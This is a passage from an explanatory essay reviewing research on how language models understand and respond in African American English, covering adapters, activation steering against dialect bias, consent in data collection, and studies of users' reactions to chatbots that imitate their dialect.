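For their system, DADA, Liu, Held and Yang trained nearly 200 adapters, each on sentences rewritten with a single grammar rule, such as dropping "is". They then trained another component to decide how much weight to give each adapter for a given sentence. One more adapter does nothing, so that standard English can pass through unchanged. On the sentence task, DADA raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 84.0% to 85.5% in AAE and from 86.6% to 87.2% in standard English. It also made the model two and a half times as large, from 125 million parameters to 316 million.

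An adapter for AAE alone scored slightly higher in AAE, at 86.3%, but a system has to recognise AAE before it can use that adapter. This is difficult because dialects share features, and people use more or fewer of them depending on whom they are talking to. When Painter and colleagues trained a program to distinguish British, Indian and Australian English, it labelled nearly all of their models' attempts at Northern British English as Australian. DADA avoids the problem by responding to the grammar in each sentence, without first having to identify the dialect.

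Naming the dialect in a prompt can make a model perform worse. In May 2023, Liu and colleagues told ChatGPT that it was a native speaker of AAE before giving it tasks in AAE, and its average score fell from 68.4 to 59.0. Klisura and colleagues had better results with a description of the dialect's grammar. When they left the description out, first answers got worse, although checking those answers made up most of the difference. They didn't test giving the system a description of the wrong dialect.

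### Silent correction and activation steering

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026), the most detailed recent work on AAE, describes models' tendency to continue AAE text in standard English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models in the study preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The six models, all of which anyone can download, were Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.1, Phi-3 Medium, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B and a version of DeepSeek-R1.

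The researchers began with 17,479 tweets in AAE. They had Gemini 3 Flash translate each into standard English and then back into AAE, and they asked the six models to label every version as positive, negative or neutral. If a tweet and its standard English translation get different labels, the cause may be the dialect or a change in meaning during translation. The back-translation helps to distinguish the two, because any meaning lost in the standard English version should also be missing from the back-translation. If the back-translation still gets the same label as the original tweet, the translation probably did not change the meaning in a way that affects the label.

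The researchers therefore calculated how often the labels agreed across dialects among tweets that passed this test:

agreement = P(AAE label = standard label | AAE label = back-translated AAE label)

They used only tweets whose back-translation native speakers had judged natural. The table shows how often the labels disagreed, with and without these restrictions.

| Model | Different labels, all tweets | Different labels, tweets that passed |
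|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 15% | 13% |
| Phi-4 | 19% | 17% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 21% | 19% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 22% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 48% |

The two highest figures, for Llama and DeepSeek, are the least informative. The published results imply that these models gave different labels to the two AAE versions of a tweet about half the time. A model that inconsistent will sometimes give both AAE versions the same label by chance and the standard version a different one, even if dialect has no effect. The other four models gave the two AAE versions different labels for fewer than one tweet in ten, so their results are much better evidence of a dialect effect.

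Even for those four, the effect may partly reflect register. Back-translation can restore a tweet's casual tone along with its grammar, so the comparison doesn't separate tone from grammar. In one example continuation from the study, Gemini turned a mild swear word, repeated three times, into "nonsense", so a model may have preferred that version because it was more polite.

The preference for standard English also depended on how the researchers measured it. All six models predicted standard English continuations more easily, even after an AAE opening. But when the models had to choose between two continuations, Phi-4 picked the AAE one 40% of the time, and 60% when the tweets were split at a different point. The researchers think the second split made the mismatched halves join badly.

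To reduce the bias, the researchers used activation steering, which changes a model's calculations as it runs without retraining it. A model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The method has three steps:

1. Feed the model 7,000 pairs of AAE and standard English texts, and average the difference in activations at each layer. This gives a "dialect direction".
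2. Find the four layers that matter most. The researchers scrambled the model's representation of AAE features, such as "ain't", and restored one layer at a time to see which restorations moved the model's preference back towards AAE.
3. While the model runs, add the dialect direction to the activations in those four layers.

For each layer, the change is

new activations = old activations + β × w × d

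where d is the dialect direction, w is larger for layers that matter more, and β sets the overall strength. If β is too small, little changes, and if it is too large, some models get worse at standard English.

In tests on 2,000 new pairs, steering raised agreement between sentiment labels by 4 to 14 points. Phi-4 went from 74% to 86% and Phi-3 from 73% to 77%. Steered models also chose the AAE continuation after an AAE opening 18 to 24 points more often, compared with a gain of 6 to 12 points from conventional extra training. Three AAE speakers from the research team compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which were steered. They judged the steered one a better match for the writer's dialect 73% of the time and the unsteered one 10%.

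The side effects were mostly small. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed by at most 2.5 points. Standard English text became less than 5% harder to predict for five models, but 19% harder for Phi-3. Steering requires access to a model's internal calculations, so only the companies that run models like GPT-6 or Claude could apply it to them.

Labels still differed across dialects for between 14% and 37% of the tweets. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because a model that mislabels both versions of a tweet in the same way still counts as consistent. The researchers didn't test whether steering helps a model answer questions in AAE, and there is reason to doubt that it would help with the tenant's message. One average direction, taken over thousands of tweets, may signal that the text is in AAE, but it is unlikely to supply the meaning of "been knowing" if the model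 never learned it.

### Collecting text and speech

Better training and better tests both need more language from dialect speakers. The 17,479 tweets came from an older collection that academics may use for non-commercial research. Its creators inferred which tweets were in AAE partly from where the users lived. A researcher can follow the licence without having the consent of the users, who were writing to their friends. The researchers removed user names and links, but a distinctive tweet can sometimes be traced by searching for its words.

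Hiring speakers, as Lin and colleagues did, makes consent much easier to get and lets people say what they would write to a chatbot. But it is slow and expensive, and a small group can't represent a whole dialect. The three speakers who checked the tweets came from the West Coast and the Northeast, and the researchers say they still need people from the South.

Recordings would be especially useful for forms such as stressed "been", because typing leaves out the stress. They are also more sensitive than text, since a voice can identify the speaker. A community might reasonably let a health service use its recordings but refuse the police. Such an agreement needs somebody with the authority to enforce it, and it has to be in place before training starts, because developers can't easily remove one group's recordings from a finished model.

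### Whether the solution can be technological

Falbo and LaCroix argue that technology alone cannot solve cultural smothering. Mire and colleagues likewise write that more data and engineering are not a complete fix, because racial bias learned in pretraining can persist even when a model's outward behavior improves.

The tenant's case suggests that better models could still make a difference. A chatbot that understood "been knowing", or asked about it, could spare her the cost of the floor. Even if a housing association has excellent intentions, its chatbot will go on misreading her until engineers change it.

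Other harms, such as stereotyping, don't come from misunderstanding, so improving comprehension won't solve them. Hofmann and colleagues' results suggest that a model could understand every word of the tenant's message and still apply old stereotypes to her. Steering might make this worse, since a signal that the text is AAE could strengthen whatever else the model associates with AAE. Engineers can test for that effect, so stereotyping is partly a technical problem too.

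Better comprehension could also create new risks. Mire and colleagues warn that models which understand AAE could make surveillance of its speakers more effective. Painter and colleagues point out that dialect-sensitive models could help someone infer where a writer comes from or which group they belong to. For example, a landlord's chatbot that recognises AAE to help a tenant also gathers information about her that she may not have wanted to give the landlord.

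*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* criticises translation for erasing the dialect, and Klisura and colleagues concede that it may reinforce dominant norms. How much this matters depends on who sees the translation. If the chatbot translates the tenant's question only for its own use, she has still written in her own dialect and loses nothing, provided the translation keeps her meaning. But if it rewrites her complaint in standard English and sends it to the landlord without asking her, it has code-switched on her behalf in front of someone whose opinion may affect her.

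Falbo and LaCroix are right that technology is not enough, although it can help the tenant much more than their examples suggest. The manager who objected to Destiny Tompkins's braids had no trouble understanding her, and no language model would have changed his mind. The tenant may also keep trimming her messages for months after an update because nobody has told her that the chatbot now understands them. A housing association that buys a better chatbot still has to decide whether tenants who would rather not use it can speak to a person.

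## What happens when models answer in the user's dialect

Even when a chatbot understands the tenant's message about the leak, by default it will almost always answer in standard English, which is itself a dialect. With output adaptation, it answers in the user's dialect instead. The tenant might take an answer in African American English (AAE) as a sign that the chatbot understands her, or she might feel that it is making fun of her.

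### What models write by default

In a study by Fleisig and colleagues, native speakers found GPT-3.5's default replies to minority varieties of English more condescending. The researchers also measured how much of each variety appeared in the replies. They chose ten distinctive features for each of ten varieties and sent the model about 50 messages in each variety. Two reviewers then looked for the features in the messages and replies, and the counts below are averages of their results.

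| Variety | Features in the messages | Features in the replies | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 295 | 230 | 78% |
| Standard British English | 291 | 210 | 72% |
| Indian English | 73 | 12 | 16% |
| Nigerian English | 44 | 5.5 | 13% |
| Kenyan English | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| African American English | 63 | 2 | 3% |
| Jamaican English | 51 | 1 | 2% |

The comparison makes GPT-3.5 look more selective than it was. The standard American features include the "-s" in "that helps", which appears in almost any English text, so the model would have used it however the message was written. In effect, GPT-3.5 wrote standard English to everyone. The dialect features that survived were mostly words it repeated from the message, such as "nyama choma" (Kenyan grilled meat). Nineteen Kenyan messages left out an article, but only one reply did. Even British users got Americanised answers,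 with distinctively British spelling in 45% of their messages but only about 5% of the replies.

De Timmerman and colleagues gave newer models a better chance to pick up AAE. They used 100 excerpts from interviews that African American interviewers had recorded with people close to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini then wrote the next turn of each conversation 50 times, using a one-line summary of what the speaker had actually said. The instructions didn't mention dialect. At least one of five AAE features appeared in 14% of the real turns, 7.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's and 7.1% of Gemini's. When Gemini reasoned before writing, its share fell to 5.0%.

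These models were playing a person in a conversation, so they might use even less AAE when they answer as a chatbot. The gap between people and models is uncertain because the figure for people comes from only 100 turns. The program that counted the features was also trained on the same collection of interviews, which may have made it better at detecting AAE in real speech than in the models' writing. Even so, the models didn't lack knowledge of AAE. Gemini with reasoning was the best at recognising AAE features in the excerpts, but it used them least.

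### Telling a model to imitate

Fleisig and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 to match the style and tone of each message. Native speakers scored these imitations 6% lower for comprehension and 9% higher for stereotyping than its default replies. GPT-4's imitations scored 10% higher than GPT-3.5's for comprehension and 6% higher for both warmth and friendliness, but 18% higher for stereotyping.

That last figure covers all ten varieties. Stereotyping rose by 14% for the eight minority varieties and by 39% for standard American and British English. Americans and Britons also thought GPT-4 was stereotyping them, so part of the problem may be that a model exaggerates any style it tries to copy. The speakers didn't rate any replies that GPT-4 wrote without the instruction, so it isn't clear how much of the stereotyping came from the instruction rather than the model.

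Some speakers found the imitation exaggerated. A Singaporean called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in one reply "slightly cringeworthy". But an AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the very idea of a chatbot reproducing AAE, and a better imitation wouldn't resolve that objection.

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, checked how closely such imitations resemble real speech. They had GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3 8B each write 1,000 interviews in the voice of an African American man or woman, and compared these with transcripts of real interviews. The real interviewees said "ain't" in about 85 of every 10,000 sentences. Gemma used it in 254, Llama in 159 and GPT-4o mini in fewer than one.

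The counts of grammatical features are less reliable. Habitual "be" appeared in about 30 of every 10,000 real sentences and in 5 to 14 of every 10,000 sentences from the models. The program that searched for it was 99% accurate on a test sample, but a 1% error rate could mean 100 mistakes in 10,000 sentences, more than three times the number of real cases. "Ain't" is much easier to count because it is a fixed word.

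Dunlap and McCoy also read ten interviews by each model. Many featured absent fathers, gangs and sirens, with basketball or the army as the way out. In some, the speakers expressed pride in Black history or described mentoring young people. The prompt gave the speaker's race and city and asked for a life story, so the stereotypes may have come from those details rather than the dialect. When the researchers asked only for tweets in AAE about everyday topics, the tweets' topics were mostly unproblematic.

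Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, got better results by giving the models real AAE to continue and real examples to follow. 228 Black Americans read continuations of interviews and tweets without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and rated statements about them from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). For the interviews, their average agreement that the text contained features of AAE was 0.18 for real speech and 1.18 for GPT-4o mini. They mostly disagreed that either sounded like mockery (−0.88 for real speech and −0.57 for the model), and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Llama 3 did worse on tweets, averaging 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for real tweets.

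Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that a model that seems to use more AAE than real speakers may be exaggerating the dialect. One continuation by a third model, Mixtral, included "real hard fo' me tuh concentrate, ya feel me?", and a rater strongly agreed that it sounded like mockery. Spellings such as "fo'" and "tuh" make a text look like AAE, but Dunlap and McCoy counted mostly grammar. A model can therefore use too little AAE grammar and still seem to exaggerate the dialect.

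### Two assistants and a hidden gorilla

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on how people react to a model that uses their dialect. The participants were 498 Black Americans who use AAE and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who use Queer slang, which draws a good deal from AAE and drag culture. Each person interacted with two agents, one that used standard English and one that used AAE or Queer slang.

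Participants watched part of a short video made to test attention, such as one in which a gorilla walks through a basketball game. They were then asked hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they saw a suggestion from the agent and chose either "Use LLM's response" or "I'll figure it out myself". They believed they would earn points for accepting good suggestions and rejecting bad ones.

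The researchers had written the suggestions in advance with the help of GPT-4. Each suggestion left out the answer and contained only a friendly phrase, such as "I'd be happy to help", and an expression of moderate confidence, such as "I would say it's", so participants could judge the agent only by its language. GPT-4 translated the phrases into AAE using real examples as a guide, and wrote the Queer slang version by imitating celebrities such as the drag performer RuPaul. The researchers kept a phrase only if at least four out of five people recognised the intended dialect or slang in it.

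They report the results as effect sizes, written d, which express a difference between two averages in terms of how much the scores vary:

d = (average for the standard English agent − average for the other agent) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. If the standard deviation were one point on a seven-point trust scale, a d of 0.19 would mean people trusted the standard English agent about a fifth of a point more. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In the table, positive figures favour the standard English agent, and an asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

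| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting suggestions | 0.12 | 0.08* |
| Trust | 0.19 | −0.03* |
| Satisfaction | 0.20 | 0.07* |
| Lack of frustration | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Sense of connection with the agent | −0.05* | −0.23 |
| Overall preference | 0.44 | 0.01* |

AAE speakers liked the standard English agent somewhat better on most measures, but the difference in their behavior was tiny. Their overall preference was clearer. They chose between the two agents, so a d of 0.44 probably means that 60% to 70% chose standard English, depending on how the researchers calculated it, and a large minority chose AAE. Queer slang speakers were evenly split. They felt more connected to the agent that used their slang, but it also frustrated them more. According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on the standard English agent, but the difference was not statistically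 significant for Queer slang speakers.

The figures leave out everyone who didn't think the agent had used the intended dialect or slang. Going by the participants' reported genders, this left 399 AAE speakers and 406 Queer slang speakers, so the check removed about a fifth of the first group and a sixth of the second. Excluding people who never noticed the AAE makes sense, but the check may also have excluded people who found it too fake to count as AAE. If so, the figures understate how much people disliked it.

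Participants also never wrote to the agents in AAE. They read questions in standard English, clicked a button and got answers in AAE, which would be odd in a conversation between people even if the AAE were perfect. The experiment didn't test what happens when the user writes in AAE first, as the tenant does. An answer in the same dialect might seem more natural to her.

Relying on an agent more was no better than relying on it less, because neither agent's suggestions contained an answer. If standard English makes people more willing to accept such suggestions, its use is also a concern.

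### Setting and voice

Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans when they would want a model to use AAE, and the answers depended heavily on the setting. Respondents could choose standard English every time, AAE every time, automatic detection, an option to switch, or no preference. Most chose standard English or the option to switch. They preferred standard English for email but were more accepting of automatic detection for text messages, where the software completes what the user is already writing. They were also more open to AAE from a personal assistant than in formal settings.

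Whether people read or hear the chatbot also matters. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had three models rewrite a chatbot's lines in light, medium or heavy AAE. The lines came from 100 ready-made conversations in which the chatbot played roles such as a doctor, teacher or shop assistant. Twelve students who had grown up around AAE and used it often rated the written versions. Standard English scored best on every quality, and by a wide margin on trustworthiness and how well the language suited the role, but light and medium AAE were about as inoffensive as standard English. Heavy AAE did worst, perhaps because the models produced it largely by respelling words to show pronunciation, which they did more than three times per turn.

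Eight students rated spoken versions, with different results. The most successful chatbot had an African American voice but used standard English wording. The students rated it as better at understanding the user, easier to talk to and more like themselves than the chatbot with a standard American voice. They also rated the African American voice with light AAE above the standard chatbot for warmth and for how much they wanted to use it.

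With so few raters, all from one university, small differences mean little. The students also judged other people's conversations, so none of them needed the chatbot's help. But the overall pattern makes sense, because AAE is mainly a spoken variety and many of its speakers also use standard English, so a Black doctor or teacher who talks like the most successful chatbot is familiar. Sandoval and colleagues' raters likewise tended to agree slightly that standard English from radio interviews sounded like something a Black American would say. A familiar accent may give listeners some of the warmth of AAE without the awkward spellings and uncertain grammar of a written imitation.

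### Switching that follows rules

Research on bilingual chatbots helps show whether people dislike chatbots that switch languages or only those that do it badly. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (Geckt, Fricke and Wintner, 2025), fluent Spanish speakers living in the United States played a map game with GPT-4. One player described a route and the other tried to draw it.

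In the first experiment, the researchers varied when the chatbot changed language. When it switched at random, participants found communication harder and rated their enjoyment at 70.0 out of 100, compared with 83.6 when the researchers left its replies alone. Having it always reply in the language of the user's last message made no significant difference, but GPT-4 already tended to do so without the rule, so this doesn't show that matching is useless. More surprisingly, users didn't significantly mind when the chatbot always replied in the other language. They may find a consistent rule, even an awkward one, easier to accept than random switching.

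In the second experiment, the chatbot put English nouns into Spanish sentences. "Fork" is masculine in Spanish ("el tenedor") and "spoon" is feminine ("la cuchara"). Bilinguals often use the masculine "el" with either English noun, so "el spoon" is common, but they don't say "la fork". When the chatbot used phrases like "la fork", enjoyment fell to 74.7, from 86.0 for plain Spanish. Phrases like "el spoon" did not lower enjoyment. Users found those instructions easier to understand than plain Spanish, and their routes came closer to the original.

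"El spoon" breaks a rule of textbook Spanish but follows the habits of people who mix the two languages. Something similar may apply to AAE. A model that drops "is" without following the dialect's rules will produce sentences such as "What it?", which AAE speakers wouldn't say, just as bilinguals wouldn't say "la fork". That could make answers harder to follow and less pleasant to read. But the evidence comes from mixing two languages, and speakers of a stigmatised dialect may object to a model using it even when the grammar is flawless.

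A model told to match the user's language can also get the language wrong. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) studied 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, Caribbean islands where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole called Papiamentu or Papiamento. The students talked to GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick, both instructed to reply entirely in the language of the latest message. One student wrote in Papiamentu, got an answer in Spanish, and switched to English to type "Speak Papiamentu!" Another wrote two words in Dutch, got a mix of Dutch and Papiamentu that was hard to follow, and replied in English, "I didn't understand the question."

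### Why people turn imitation down

Basoah and colleagues asked participants to explain which agent they preferred. They sorted the AAE speakers' comments into categories, including these:

| Comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Standard English agent is easy to understand | 15.6% |
| Standard English agent is suitably formal | 11.6% |
| AAE agent feels familiar or relatable | 8.8% |
| Standard English agent is reliable | 5.4% |
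| AAE agent sounds unnatural | 3.4% |
| AAE agent doesn't seem serious | 2.6% |
| AAE agent uses improper English | 1.6% |
| AAE agent is disrespectful | 1.4% |

In their discussion, Basoah and colleagues attribute the preference for standard English mainly to the model's failure to use AAE naturally and respectfully. Their counts don't fit that explanation very well, because far more people mentioned clarity and formality than disrespect. A person who feels mocked may write only that the other agent is clearer, but the counts can't show how often that happened.

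The objections to mockery are still serious. One participant said the AAE agent "sounds like a joke". Another didn't want AI to talk this way, particularly if the person programming it wasn't Black. Basoah and colleagues suggest that people see AAE as belonging to a community, which a program can't join. If so, more accurate AAE might make matters worse, because the program would sound more like a member of a community it doesn't belong to. But people who object only to clumsy AAE could come to like a better version.

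Expectations about machines also matter. One AAE speaker wrote that the standard English agent sounded "normal and like an actual AI". The Caribbean students mostly used Papiamentu or Papiamento with family and friends, and Dutch at university, but English with AI. Their conversations in the study by Bush and colleagues were also mostly in English, although the chatbot's English opening message may have encouraged that. In the conversation about local food and culture, the share of messages in Spanish or the local Creole rose from 15% to 24%. Everyone had that conversation second, so some students may just have become more relaxed by then.

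Some comments repeat the stigma attached to AAE. One participant wrote that the standard English agent sounded "like an intelligent being", while the AAE agent sounded as if it didn't know "how to speak proper English". People who have heard all their lives that their dialect is bad English may prefer a chatbot that avoids it. Giving them an AAE chatbot anyway wouldn't solve this, since they would still feel insulted. But their preference doesn't show that standard English is naturally better for serious subjects. Finch and colleagues suggest that tastes might change as people come across more chatbots that speak in different ways, though nobody has tested this for AAE yet.

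One queer slang speaker wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Queer slang speakers may have been more tolerant because they usually learn the slang later in life, whereas many AAE speakers grow up with AAE at home, as Basoah and colleagues point out. The phrases may also explain the difference, because GPT-4 based the slang on drag performers, whose style is already exaggerated for an audience. Exaggeration may therefore have sounded less false in the slang than in AAE.

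### Guessing a dialect or offering a choice

To answer the tenant in AAE automatically, a chatbot has to infer from her writing that she uses it. Current models can probably do this quite well. In the study by De Timmerman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning found 98% of the excerpts that contained a given AAE feature, averaged over the five features. When it flagged an excerpt as containing a feature, it was right 85% of the time. One linguist labelled all the excerpts, so these figures depend on that linguist's judgement.

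A dialect feature in a user's message doesn't establish which dialect the user speaks, let alone the user's race. Dunlap and McCoy note that Southern American English shares many of the features they counted. A chatbot that treats double negatives as a sign of AAE might therefore answer a white Southerner in AAE, while a Black user who writes standard English would get standard English back, even if she preferred something else.

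A chatbot that answers in the dialect it thinks the user speaks reveals its guess, which could stay hidden if the system used it only to interpret her messages. The tenant would learn that the chatbot had classified her and might wonder what else it had inferred, such as her income or whether she was likely to pay her rent. This could make her more guarded even if the guess about her dialect was correct.

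An option to switch dialects would avoid the guesswork, and it was one of the most popular answers in Sandoval and colleagues' survey. The user could choose AAE for jokes and standard English for a letter to her landlord, and someone who found AAE from a machine insulting would never have to see it. But a saved setting also gives the company information about her, so it should affect only the style of the answers. People who said in the survey that they wanted the option might not use it, since people often leave settings alone.

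De Timmerman and colleagues think a model should respond to the context without being asked, because otherwise the work of getting fair treatment falls on the people these systems already serve badly. This is a strong argument about comprehension, since nobody should have to change a setting before a chatbot will understand "been knowing". It is weaker for the style of the reply, because many AAE speakers don't want the model to match their dialect and a wrong guess can offend. The best default is probably to understand every dialect and answer in plain standard English, with an easy way to ask for something else.

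### What the tenant would tell it

These studies measured how people react to a chatbot's output, not whether they withhold content from it. Basoah and colleagues' participants pressed buttons, and Finch and colleagues' students rated conversations that other people were supposed to have had. Someone who prefers a standard English agent or enjoys an AAE one won't necessarily tell it more or trust it with details such as her rent arrears.

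The research on bilingual users comes a little closer, because those users wrote their own messages. Bush and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Choi and colleagues, in which multilingual people avoided languages they didn't expect a conversational agent to handle and changed how they talked after it failed. These people restyled what they said, but it's unclear whether they also said less. The Caribbean students didn't report feeling less comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person.

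An answer in AAE could lead the tenant to say more or less in her next message. It might convince her that the chatbot can follow her, so that she stops trimming her messages, which would be good if the chatbot did understand her. But a model can write passable AAE and still misread "been knowing", and GPT-3.5's replies showed less comprehension when it imitated its users. If the chatbot had misread her, the friendly style would make her more likely to believe bad advice about the floor. If she took the style as mockery, she might stop writing even to a chatbot that had understood her.

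Researchers could use the map game to test this. They know exactly what is on the map, so they can count the landmarks a player leaves out when describing the route. They could have AAE speakers describe one route to a chatbot that answers in standard English and another to one that answers in AAE, then compare the omissions.
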